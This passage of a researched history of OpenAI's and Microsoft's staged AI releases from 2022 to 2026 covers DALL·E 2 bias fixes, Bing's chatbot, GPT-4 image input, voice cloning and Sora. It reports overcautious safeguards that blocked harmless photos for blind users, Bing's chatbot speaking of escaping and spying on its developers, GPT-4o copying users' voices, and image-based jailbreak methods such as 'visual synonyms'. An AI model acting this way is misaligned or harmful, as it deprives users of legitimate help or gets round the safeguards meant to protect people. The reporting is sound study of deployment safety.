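The announcement also didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". He then asked for pixel art of a person with a text sign, and the sign read "FEMALE". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported these tests and others like them. The system seemed to be adding a word to the end of the unfinished prompts,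 which the model then used as the text of the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent words rarely appeared in generated images unless they were in the prompt.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person, the system specified a race and gender for the model to draw, with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to DALL·E 2 for the magazine's own tests.

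People who already had access publicly explained what OpenAI had left out of its announcement. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said such secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how biased a model was. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the social causes of the bias. The Daily Beast also objected that the technique did nothing about the root of the problem.

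OpenAI could apply the technique without retraining the model, but whether it worked well is less clear. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), an outside audit, found that 70% of the people DALL·E 2 drew for the prompt "person" were men. If the system had been adding genders to these prompts in proportion to the world's population, and the model had followed them, about half should have been women. The technique may not have applied to the version the researchers tested, or the model may have ignored some of the added words. The audit found cases where the model ignored such words in a prompt. Requests for a "black mail carrier" and a "black crane operator" produced white people, and 5% of the images for prompts that named a gender showed the other one, though that rate is too low to explain the 70% share on its own.

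Later image generators had similar difficulties. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts reworded for diversity on five models, including DALL·E 2's successor, DALL·E 3. With the reworded prompts, every chief executive and software engineer that DALL·E 3 depicted was a woman, while in other models the effect varied by job. Baum and Villasenor (2024) described other attempts that had backfired, either by failing to produce diversity or by adding it where it did not fit. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested how several generations of image models portrayed occupations and found that none produced substantial racial diversity. Early users helped OpenAI evaluate its first response to the problem, but neither OpenAI nor its competitors had a dependable solution.

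Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox in 2022 that the field had no standard way to measure such biases. Without one, OpenAI could report that its images had become more diverse, but outsiders had no agreed limit on bias for judging whether the model was ready for more users.

### Stated triggers and competition

OpenAI gave much the same reason for every expansion. In May it said it would admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. In July it said the new technique, the limits on faces, more accurate filters and better monitoring had helped it gain the confidence to invite more users. In September it said learning from real-world use had allowed it to improve its safety systems, which made wider availability possible. Its product page, *DALL·E 2*, calls the process "phased deployment based on learning".

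Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI added safeguards between phases, and users could see several of them at work. Years later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* said that a new image generator benefited from lessons learned in deploying DALL·E. By 2026, OpenAI was checking prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures in ChatGPT Images 2.0, extending the kind of filtering it had used in 2022. But OpenAI never said what rate of violations or degree of bias would have made it postpone an expansion of DALL·E 2.

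OpenAI also faced growing competition. Google announced its image generator Imagen in May, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI expands access to its DALL-E text-to-image model* mentioned it in July as a coming rival. Google kept Imagen closed, so it could threaten OpenAI's reputation for leading the field but not yet take its users. Midjourney could take users because it opened its image generator to the public in mid-July, within about a week of OpenAI's million invitations. VentureBeat discussed OpenAI's September opening alongside Midjourney's launch and the August release of Stable Diffusion.

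Stable Diffusion's weights leaked while Stability AI was still offering only hosted access, and the company then published them as planned. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) described Stable Diffusion as having next to no safety filters. After August, people who wanted to make deceptive pictures had an alternative to DALL·E 2, so OpenAI's waitlist protected the public less than it had in April.

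OpenAI restored face editing the month after Stable Diffusion's release and ended the waitlist nine days later. Neither announcement mentioned competitors, though the timing suggests that they may have influenced the decisions. But OpenAI had already shown that it meant to widen access before either Midjourney's open beta or Stable Diffusion's release. In April it spoke of offering the model through other companies' apps, and in May of admitting people faster. Competitors therefore seem more likely to have affected how quickly OpenAI widened access than whether it did.

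Better evidence comes from Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. He told Vox, while only a few hundred people had access, that some of OpenAI's researchers "were excited to get this out in the world" because they saw others catching up. He was explaining the first release, so the remark does not prove that competition caused the later expansions, but it does show that some researchers were already thinking about competition when OpenAI was at its most cautious. It was also an awkward admission for someone in his position, which makes it more credible than a general statement of confidence in safety.

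OpenAI had warned in its April risk document that even if the preview did no direct harm, demonstrating the technology could add to this competition by leading others to invest more in it. A small first phase limits who can misuse a model, but rivals can still see what the model can do.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to expand. Michigan Public (2022) described the company in July as financially backed by Microsoft and competing with Google, Amazon and Facebook. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), new users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit paid for four new images, so images made with purchased credits cost about three cents each. Users could also sell what they made, including images from the research preview, and some were already planning children's books, newsletters and games.

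When OpenAI ended the waitlist in September and let anyone sign up, it was already testing an API with several customers and said it would soon offer the API more broadly. About a month later, the API opened the model to other companies' apps, as OpenAI had hoped in April.

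## GPT-4: Bing's chat preview and the delayed image input, 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that searched the web and answered questions in conversation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $10 billion. Bing's first users were trying GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI launched it under its own name in March.

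Millions of people signed up for the waitlist for Bing's chat preview, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat's daily turn limit to 120* (2023). Microsoft admitted some of them, from more than 169 countries, in the first week.

GPT-4 could also read images, but OpenAI rolled out this feature much more slowly. It announced image input in March, tried it with blind users and then with developers, and began releasing it widely in late September.

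### Bing's first ten days

Some of Bing's first users soon got hostile or erratic replies. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also insisted that he was not happily married. A reporter at The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft and got a story about spying on the chatbot's developers through their webcams, one of the examples collected in *Bing Unbound*. Other users reported insults and sulking.

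In *The new Bing & Edge*, a mostly positive account of the first week, Microsoft said that 71% of users had given Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up. It acknowledged trouble with very recent information, such as live sports scores, and with conversations of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought that very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It said most users would not run into this because it took a lot of prompting.

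A high approval rate can hide rare but serious failures. If one conversation in a thousand turned hostile, the 71% would hardly change.

About ten days into the preview, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Some users still complained on social media.

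Microsoft kept the preview open and continued admitting people from the waitlist, but it removed long conversations, where the fault had appeared, even for people who had used them harmlessly.

### Why earlier testing had missed the problem

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). In GBH's (2023) report on the chatbot's outbursts, Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who promoted the new Bing, said the company did not regret the release, because it could find only so much in a lab and had to test with customers.

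Scott's claim seems too strong, since a Microsoft employee could have goaded the chatbot for two hours. But someone would have had to think of doing so, and Microsoft had designed the chatbot mainly for people who wanted an answer to a question. In its account of the first week, Microsoft conceded that it had not fully envisioned people using chat for "social entertainment" or for exploring the world more generally. A few users had kept a single conversation going for two hours.

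Long conversations are also harder to test because a chatbot produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user is rude and the model copies the tone, its rude reply becomes part of that text and makes another rude reply more likely. A tester who asks only one or two questions will stop before this can build up. The number of possible conversations also multiplies with every turn, so testers can try most kinds of opening question but only a tiny share of possible twenty-question conversations.

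Very long conversations were also rare in ordinary use. Microsoft said about 1% reached 50 messages, so a team that held 100 typical conversations would expect only one to get that long, and the person holding it might never have provoked the chatbot.

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to formally review models before release, and Microsoft later said that they had used its process for GPT-4. The review included finding out what a model could do, which is a somewhat different task from finding out how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation with a user who is trying to provoke it.

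Microsoft may also have missed a warning from an earlier phase. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied in part, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but noted how closely it resembled what Roose and others saw three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. It said that what it learned from those tests had informed the new Bing.

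Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping company Nomic who drew attention to the post, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If the post was genuine, a small early phase had exposed the fault, but the report may never have reached the engineers, or they may have discounted it because the chatbot in India used older models. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's post when Fortune asked. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the Indian test at first, or what it might have learned from it.

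Microsoft had another reason to expect users to provoke the chatbot. In 2016 it had released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and quickly withdrawn it when users got it to produce racist and sexist messages. Scott called Tay a catalyst for the company's later work on such problems.

### Lifting the cap and ending the waitlist

Microsoft raised the cap within days, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the company wrote that it intended to bring back longer chats and was working on how to do so responsibly. It also added a counter of users' remaining turns and let them choose between more precise and more creative answers.

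On 8 March Microsoft raised the limits to 10 turns per conversation and 120 a day. Mehdi attributed the increase to engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience" in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced. Microsoft then allowed 15 turns per conversation and, by 25 March, 20 per conversation and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

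Raising the cap in steps was a sensible way to look for where the trouble returned. But Microsoft had first noticed the trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, so good behaviour at six or ten turns was weak evidence that it had fixed the cause. The first real test came in the second half of March, when users could again hold conversations that long. In announcing the increases, Microsoft did not report how often Bing gave hostile replies before or after any of them.

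On 4 May, Microsoft ended the waitlist and let anyone with a Microsoft account use the chatbot. Microsoft (2023) attributed this to "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". It said that the preview had been critical to admitting more people, and that it and OpenAI had kept adding safeguards based on what they saw there. Users had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days. Microsoft gave much more detail about Bing's growth. Bing had passed 100 million daily users, installations of its mobile app had quadrupled since the launch, and its search market share was rising.

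Bing's preview was therefore both large and short. The hostile replies became public within about a week, partly because Microsoft had included journalists in the preview. A group of 200 trusted users, like the one that began DALL·E 2's rollout, might have found them more slowly or not at all.

OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Today (2023) in June. Business Today added that Microsoft had needed several months to get the chatbot to hold long conversations without outbursts, and that the chatbot still often gave incorrect answers.

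### Image input: 200 testers, then 16,000

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model could answer questions about pictures, but most users could enter only text. The first outside users of image input came through Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up whose app connects people who are blind or have low vision with sighted volunteers. Its tool, Be My AI, used GPT-4 to describe photos that users took or already had on their phones.

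Be My Eyes began testing with a small group of its own employees in early February. From March to early August it ran a pilot with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). By September the group had grown to 16,000, and together they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The larger group could reveal much rarer faults. In September each user requested about 1.6 descriptions a day. At that rate, the first 200 users would have requested about 310 a day in total. An error that affected one description in 10,000 would have come up about once a month in the pilot, but two or three times a day in September.

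The most common complaint about accuracy was that the tool made basic mistakes with great confidence. One tester said it had "very confidently" described an item that was not on a menu. Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, said it had described buttons that did not exist on a remote control, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald in July. A blogger for the American Foundation for the Blind found that GPT-4 nearly always described a guide dog's harness as a purse or another leather object.

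These mistakes matter more to someone who cannot see the picture. Mosen could check the remote control by touch, but a blind person cannot easily check a menu or a stranger's photograph. The testers who reported errors had presumably noticed them through touch, context or another person, so they probably missed many others.

Be My Eyes said errors became noticeably less frequent and less severe during the trial, and testers noticed that the tool got better at reading text. Neither company published an error rate. Be My Eyes still warned people not to use the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the road, and kept a button that connected them to a human volunteer.

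That was more cautious than the early publicity, and six months of use seem to have lowered both companies' expectations. Just after the trial began, OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* described a user who had navigated a railway system with point-by-point instructions on how to travel safely, and quoted the start-up's technology chief on the value of a tool that could spot a tripping hazard.

### The developer alpha and the medical questions

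OpenAI also gave more than 1,000 other testers access to image input over three months, in what it called a developer alpha. It analysed a sample of their requests from July and August, looking especially for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to block automated programs.

About 20% of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image. OpenAI found that in some of these, people asked for diagnoses or treatment, or about taking medicines. It said that this helped it refine its tests and safeguards. The system card describes the kinds of things people asked for, but OpenAI did not publish the sample size or the share of requests in each risky category.

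OpenAI had red teamers with medical training test how well GPT-4 answered medical questions. They found that the model could interpret a scan correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, and that it could confuse left and right. By convention, a doctor reads a scan as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the right side of the picture is the patient's left. A model that gets this wrong could place a tumour in the healthy lung. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical purpose.

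The alpha showed that people would ask medical questions even though OpenAI was not offering a medical product, and the experts found the answers unreliable. Without the alpha, the experts would have had to guess how much people wanted this kind of advice.

Red teamers working in fields other than medicine found that GPT-4 misidentified drugs from diagrams of their chemical structure and sometimes merged two nearby labels in a scientific figure into one meaningless term. When shown several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. It usually refused requests that named a well-known hate group, but might comply if a user supplied the symbol of an obscure one. OpenAI expected broad use to reveal many more weaknesses that depended on how users presented images.

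### Jailbreaks inside pictures

A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Until 2023, most chatbot safeguards examined typed text. With image input, people could put the forbidden request, or part of the argument meant to trick the model, in a picture, where a filter that checks only typed text would miss it.

OpenAI tested the model with screenshots of a large set of known text jailbreaks. An early version complied with at least some of them. OpenAI then added a step that extracts any text from an uploaded image and passes it through the same filter as typed text.

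People could also replace a harmful word with a picture of what it described, so that neither the text nor the image looked dangerous alone. Red teamers had used a similar technique, "visual synonyms", against DALL·E 2. To create training examples, OpenAI had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in forbidden requests, then replaced them with images from the web. Human reviewers removed the poor examples, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse the rest.

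The system card gave these results from OpenAI's internal tests:

| What the test asked the model to do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Identify a person in a photograph | More than 98% |
| Give advice on illegal or harmful acts | 97.2% |
| Draw unfounded conclusions about a person, such as their personality | 100% |
| Answer forbidden text requests shown as screenshots | 100% |

To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to stand in for less public people. It reported that the model's accuracy in naming people fell to 0%, so the few times the model answered instead of refusing, it did not give the right name.

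OpenAI said the 100% score in the screenshot test was its internal target. It had given no such threshold for GPT-3 or DALL·E 2. Because it disclosed this one along with the result, outsiders could not tell whether it had set the target in advance or would have delayed the release over a score of 97%. The test also used jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about, and people trying to defeat a safeguard will look for new ones.

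OpenAI wanted the model to refuse briefly, but it did not always do so. After training, 72.2% of its refusals to give illicit advice met this standard, up from 44.4%, as did 50% of its refusals to draw unfounded conclusions, up from 7.5%.

None of these tests measured how often the model refused harmless requests. A model that refused every question about people would have scored perfectly on identification, and blind testers had already encountered behavior close to that.

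### The conflict over faces

Be My AI's testers repeatedly told the company that they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. One tester called it "incredible" to have descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

By July 2023, the app had stopped describing faces to Mosen and told him that it had obscured them for privacy. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, explained the company's concerns in the report carried by the Deccan Herald. GPT-4 could recognise some public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other OpenAI employees. It might also misidentify someone on the verge of fame, or make unwelcome judgments about a person's gender or emotions. The report noted that Illinois and European jurisdictions require companies to get consent before using people's biometric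 information, such as a digital template of a face.

Microsoft and Google were cautious too. Microsoft was testing image input with some Bing users, and told them that a "privacy blur" hid faces. One of them, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, had found the feature in his version of Bing without being told he was joining a test. Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people, but the company's visual search tool, Lens, correctly identified Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. The companies were therefore much stricter with new chatbots than Google was with Lens, an established product.

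Blind users and OpenAI were partly arguing about different things. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), published on 18 September, Be My Eyes stressed that its users were asking for descriptions of people, such as their expression or appearance. A person can be described this way without being identified, and the company said identification raised legal questions that would take longer to settle.

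The same model could describe faces and name people. Redmond, a blind user in Ireland, wrote that the tool had once given him somebody's name without his asking. OpenAI's identification test would not have caught this, because it measured how the model responded when users asked it to identify someone. Blurring the face before the image reached the model prevented naming more reliably, but it also removed the facial details that blind users wanted to know.

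Describing people in photographs also carries risks. The tool told Redmond that someone's hair was messy, which is probably harmless. OpenAI's red teamers got a more troubling response when they asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture and it focused on her weight. People in photographs have usually not agreed to be described. Redmond compared the question to guide dogs in taxis, where society has long accepted that a blind passenger's need outweighs the driver's objection to the dog. He thought society had not yet made the equivalent decision about faces.

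In mid-September the app went from blurring faces to blocking any picture that contained one, so users could no longer get a description of the clothes or the landscape either. Redmond described boiling anger in blind users' Facebook groups, much of it directed at Be My Eyes. The company published its statement on the Monday, siding with its users and warning that it might not be able to enable full descriptions soon. The next morning it updated its privacy policy, and shortly afterwards the app was describing faces again.

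Neither company explained the reversal. When Redmond asked, Be My Eyes' chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working. The new privacy policy suggests that the obstacle was partly legal, but the timing is also consistent with a response to the protests.

In its system card, published a week later, OpenAI made an exception for Be My Eyes, saying it was designing safeguards to let the app describe faces and people without naming them. The public version of GPT-4 had stricter rules and refused most questions about a person's age or race. It also declined to name even famous people or to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, according to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*. OpenAI left open whether people with impaired vision should get special treatment in future.

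The delay kept a useful tool from most of Be My Eyes' 500,000 blind and low-vision users, who had no access between March and September and continued to depend on volunteers. Testers had access, but if the blur stayed in place from Mosen's complaint in July until 19 September, they went without reliable descriptions of faces for about two months. They had already learned what the tool could do for them, and some had heard their children described for the first time.

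It is harder to say what the delay prevented. OpenAI used those six months to train the model to refuse requests and to test it against jailbreaks. A public release in March would probably have exposed many people to a model that named strangers or stereotyped them. But the worst weeks for blind testers came from a safeguard so broad that it also blocked harmless photographs. Testers who depended on the feature pointed this out within days.

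### GPT-4o's image output

OpenAI also delayed image output in GPT-4o, a model it announced in May 2024 that could produce speech and pictures as well as text. The announcement included sample pictures, but OpenAI at first released only text output, and the model's voice mode followed a separate schedule. ChatGPT continued to make pictures with DALL·E 3 until 25 March 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4o's own image output. Free users had to wait several days longer than subscribers because demand was so heavy.

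By then OpenAI had relaxed its rules on public figures, whom it had tried to stop the DALL·E models from depicting at all. In its addendum to the GPT-4o system card, it said it would allow pictures of adult public figures, under the same restrictions as edited photographs of anyone else, such as those on sexual and hateful content. It would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

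Public figures could opt out of being depicted. Joanne Jang, who had announced DALL·E 2's first large expansion and now worked on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, wrote that the company did not want to decide who was important enough to protect. Agarwal had said in 2023 that OpenAI was considering an opt-out for face recognition, like the one Google offered to celebrities. An opt-out allows satire and news illustrations that a complete ban would prevent, but the people depicted have to request it themselves, and they may not learn of the option until a picture of them is already circulating.

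## Voice cloning: Voice Engine and what followed, 2022 to 2026

In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can read any text aloud in a voice copied from a 15-second recording. OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in September 2023, but only with voices it had chosen itself. The company later let only a few partner organisations use the model to clone new voices.

### How Voice Engine copies a voice

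OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) outlines the method. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To produce speech from new text and the 15-second sample, it starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles how the speaker in the sample would say the words.

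OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker, so cloning a new voice takes no more work than using a preset one. OpenAI made each of the six preset voices in its text-to-speech API, launched in November 2023, from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. Willison (2024), who had built a tool with that API, was surprised to learn this.

OpenAI was therefore withholding only the option to supply a different sample. It could enforce this because it hosted the model.

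| Date | Who gained access | Whose voice they could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Users of ChatGPT's voice mode | Actors OpenAI had selected |
| November 2023 | Developers, through the API | Six preset voices |
| Late 2023 | A few partners | Any speaker who consented |
| July to September 2024 | ChatGPT subscribers, through GPT-4o's voice mode | Preset voices |
| December 2025 | More API customers, with OpenAI's approval | Any speaker who recorded their consent |
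| October 2026 | All API customers | New voices made from a written description |

### The partner tests

OpenAI announced the partner tests on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, which named five of the organisations involved. Age of Learning, an education company, used cloned voices for voice-overs and for spoken replies to children. HeyGen, which makes AI avatars for businesses, translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered voices to people who cannot speak. At Lifespan, a US health system, doctors used the sound from a video recorded for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

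In the announcement, OpenAI described what partners had built but gave no test results. It did not say how many voices they had made, how many broke the rules or whether its monitoring had caught anything. One of the announcement's few technical observations was that a French speaker's cloned voice kept a French accent when speaking English.

The partners had agreed to these terms:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right.
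- They needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent.
- They could not build ways for individual users to create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace where a clip came from.

Even full figures would have shown little about misuse, as with DALL·E 2's first users. OpenAI had picked established organisations with reputations to protect, and the third rule kept out the public, including anyone who wanted to clone a person's voice to ask their relatives for money.

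OpenAI said that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It had set no comparable conditions before opening GPT-3 or DALL·E 2. But it did not say how similar was too similar, or how reliable either safeguard would have to be.

A voice can pass one of these checks and fail the other. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after listeners said it resembled the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had declined an offer to voice the chatbot. OpenAI said the voice was a different actress's natural speaking voice. A consent check would have accepted her recording. A no-go list that included Johansson might have blocked it, but that would also have stopped the other actress from licensing her own voice.

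### A postponed launch in an election year

OpenAI had planned a wider release for 7 March that year, offering the feature to 100 developers under the name Custom Voices, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). It had set prices and required the developers' apps to provide a social benefit or use the technology in innovative and responsible ways. It postponed the launch and three weeks later announced Voice Engine without opening sign-ups.

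OpenAI said in its announcement that the risks of imitating voices were especially prominent in an election year. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters had received robocalls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) reported that the authorities were still investigating the calls at the time of the announcement. The election probably explains the postponement better than the partner tests do, since OpenAI reported no finding from the tests that counted against a release. OpenAI had not given up on selling voice products, and had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the announcement.

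Several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the public, so fraudsters did not need OpenAI's version. BGR argued that releasing it would still have made abuse easier because the tool would have been cheap and simple to use. BGR also cited reports that voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024. These scams grew even though OpenAI withheld its tool, but they might have spread faster if the company had released it.

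OpenAI also meant the preview as a warning. The company had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. The advice was useful, but a demonstration would have been enough to support it.

In May 2025 the feature was still open only to partners. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was learning from their use to make the model safer and more useful, and cited uses in speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and avatars. The statement included no misuse figures and no date for a decision, and a limited phase without an end date can easily become permanent.

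### GPT-4o's voice mode

ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models together, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to speak it. GPT-4o takes in and produces sound with a single neural network. OpenAI planned to start an alpha, or early trial, of GPT-4o's voice mode with a small group of paying subscribers in late June 2024. It postponed the trial by a month, saying it needed to improve how well the model detected and refused certain content and to prepare its servers for millions of users. The alpha began on 30 July, and OpenAI extended the feature to paying subscribers generally in late September. In October it gave developers a version with six preset voices, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils gpt-realtime, its most advanced and cheaper Speech-to-Speech model* (2025).

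More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from March to late June. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the work grew from 10 people trying single exchanges with an early version to 65 people holding live conversations in the iPhone app.

In rare cases, the model began speaking in the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it burst out "No!" and continued in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, which could come from a cough or background noise in a moving car. Perhaps these messages did not clearly indicate who should speak next, so the model produced the user's side of the conversation. Somewhat similarly, Bing's chatbot had picked up its users' tone by building on the conversation so far.

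Voice Engine needed a sample to copy a new voice. With GPT-4o, every user supplies one by talking, so a ban on uploading recordings would not have prevented copying. OpenAI instead trained the model to answer in a preset voice and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it. If the voice does not match the preset, the system ends the conversation.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. As with the detector for GPT-2's text, false alarms may have been a bigger problem in use than in the tests, because real changes of voice were rare. OpenAI did not publish the mix of conversations in the test. If half of them contained a wrong voice, 96% precision would mean that the classifier also flagged about 4% of the normal ones.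 At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in one real conversation in 1,000, the system would cut off about 42 conversations wrongly for each one it cut off correctly. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

The recording of the outburst came from a red teamer, so OpenAI most likely knew about the imitation before the alpha began. OpenAI also placed extra restrictions on the alpha. For example, it told the model not to sing at all, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

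OpenAI also measured some wrongful refusals, which it had not done in its published tests of image input. When asked to identify a speaker by voice, the released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% for an early version. But it answered only 83% of the requests it should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. At release, background noise, echoes and interruptions could still make the model's safeguards less reliable, and OpenAI was working on remedies.

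Some testers spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, and one remarked that it was their last day together. OpenAI said it would need more varied users and longer studies to understand this risk. In July 2026, after two years of wide use, OpenAI replaced the voice mode with a new model, GPT-Live. It tested GPT-Live on recordings that users had agreed to share, choosing cases the old voice mode had handled poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the main version scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor. The difference was not statistically significant, but OpenAI had not shown any improvement either.

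### Custom voices and the two conditions

OpenAI revived the name Custom Voices for a feature of its newer speech models. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to it in December 2025, but customers still had to ask OpenAI's sales team and meet its eligibility criteria. The same restriction applied when OpenAI offered GPT-Live to developers in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). ChatGPT still answers only in predefined voices, and its users cannot add others. More than 150 million people a week talk to it through features such as voice and dictation (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

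To copy a voice, an approved customer must upload two recordings, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. In the first, the speaker reads a set sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it. The guide gives the sentence in 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second is the sample to copy, which can last up to 60 seconds. OpenAI rejects the sample if it comes from a different speaker.

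This largely meets the first condition from 2024. A customer cannot just copy a politician's voice from a speech, because the politician has never read the consent sentence. But someone could use another company's cloning tool to produce the sentence in the politician's voice, and the guide does not mention a check for synthetic speech. The sentence is also the same for every customer, whereas Microsoft requires speakers to give their name and the name of the company that will use the recordings, which makes it harder to pass off consent given to one company as consent given to another.

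The consent rule also seems to exclude some of the people who could benefit most from cloning. Lifespan's patient had already lost her fluent speech when doctors copied her voice from an old video. Under the published rules, she would have had to read the consent sentence aloud without a mistake. OpenAI may make exceptions for such patients, but the guide does not describe any.

OpenAI made some progress on tracing synthetic speech. Since 31 July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has carried a watermark called SynthID, and the public can check files with OpenAI's verification tool. This could help a journalist examine a suspicious clip, but is less useful to someone who has just answered a phone call.

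There is no public sign that OpenAI has met the second condition. Neither its guide to custom voices nor its terms mention a no-go list. The lack of a list matters less for voices made from recordings, because OpenAI approves each customer and the speaker must consent. But on 16 October 2026, OpenAI began letting all API customers create voices from a written description of qualities such as accent, age, pitch and hoarseness. These voices need no recording, so OpenAI has no speaker whose consent it could check, and a user could describe a celebrity's voice without naming the celebrity.

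The guide tells customers not to ask for imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent, and exclude these voices from OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims against customers. With a no-go list, OpenAI would compare the finished voice with those of prominent people and block a close match, whatever the customer had typed. It may do this without saying so. OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that its red teamers found GPT-Live complied by default with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation. That report came three months before OpenAI opened the new feature to everyone. OpenAI has not published a test of how closely a described voice can resemble a real person's.

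## Sora: from invited artists to closure, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, OpenAI showed the public its first clips from Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions. It gave invited artists access to the model for most of that year and opened it to paying adults in December. Sora 2 followed in September 2025 with a social app that reached a million downloads in five days. OpenAI closed the app less than seven months after launching it.

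| Start of phase | Who could use Sora | Rules and features |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | More than 300 invited artists, designers and filmmakers | Free access; testers had to keep some details confidential |
| 9 December 2024 | Paying ChatGPT users aged 18 or over, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Only a pilot group could upload pictures or videos of people |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI's staff | A trial of the Sora 2 app, a week before its launch |
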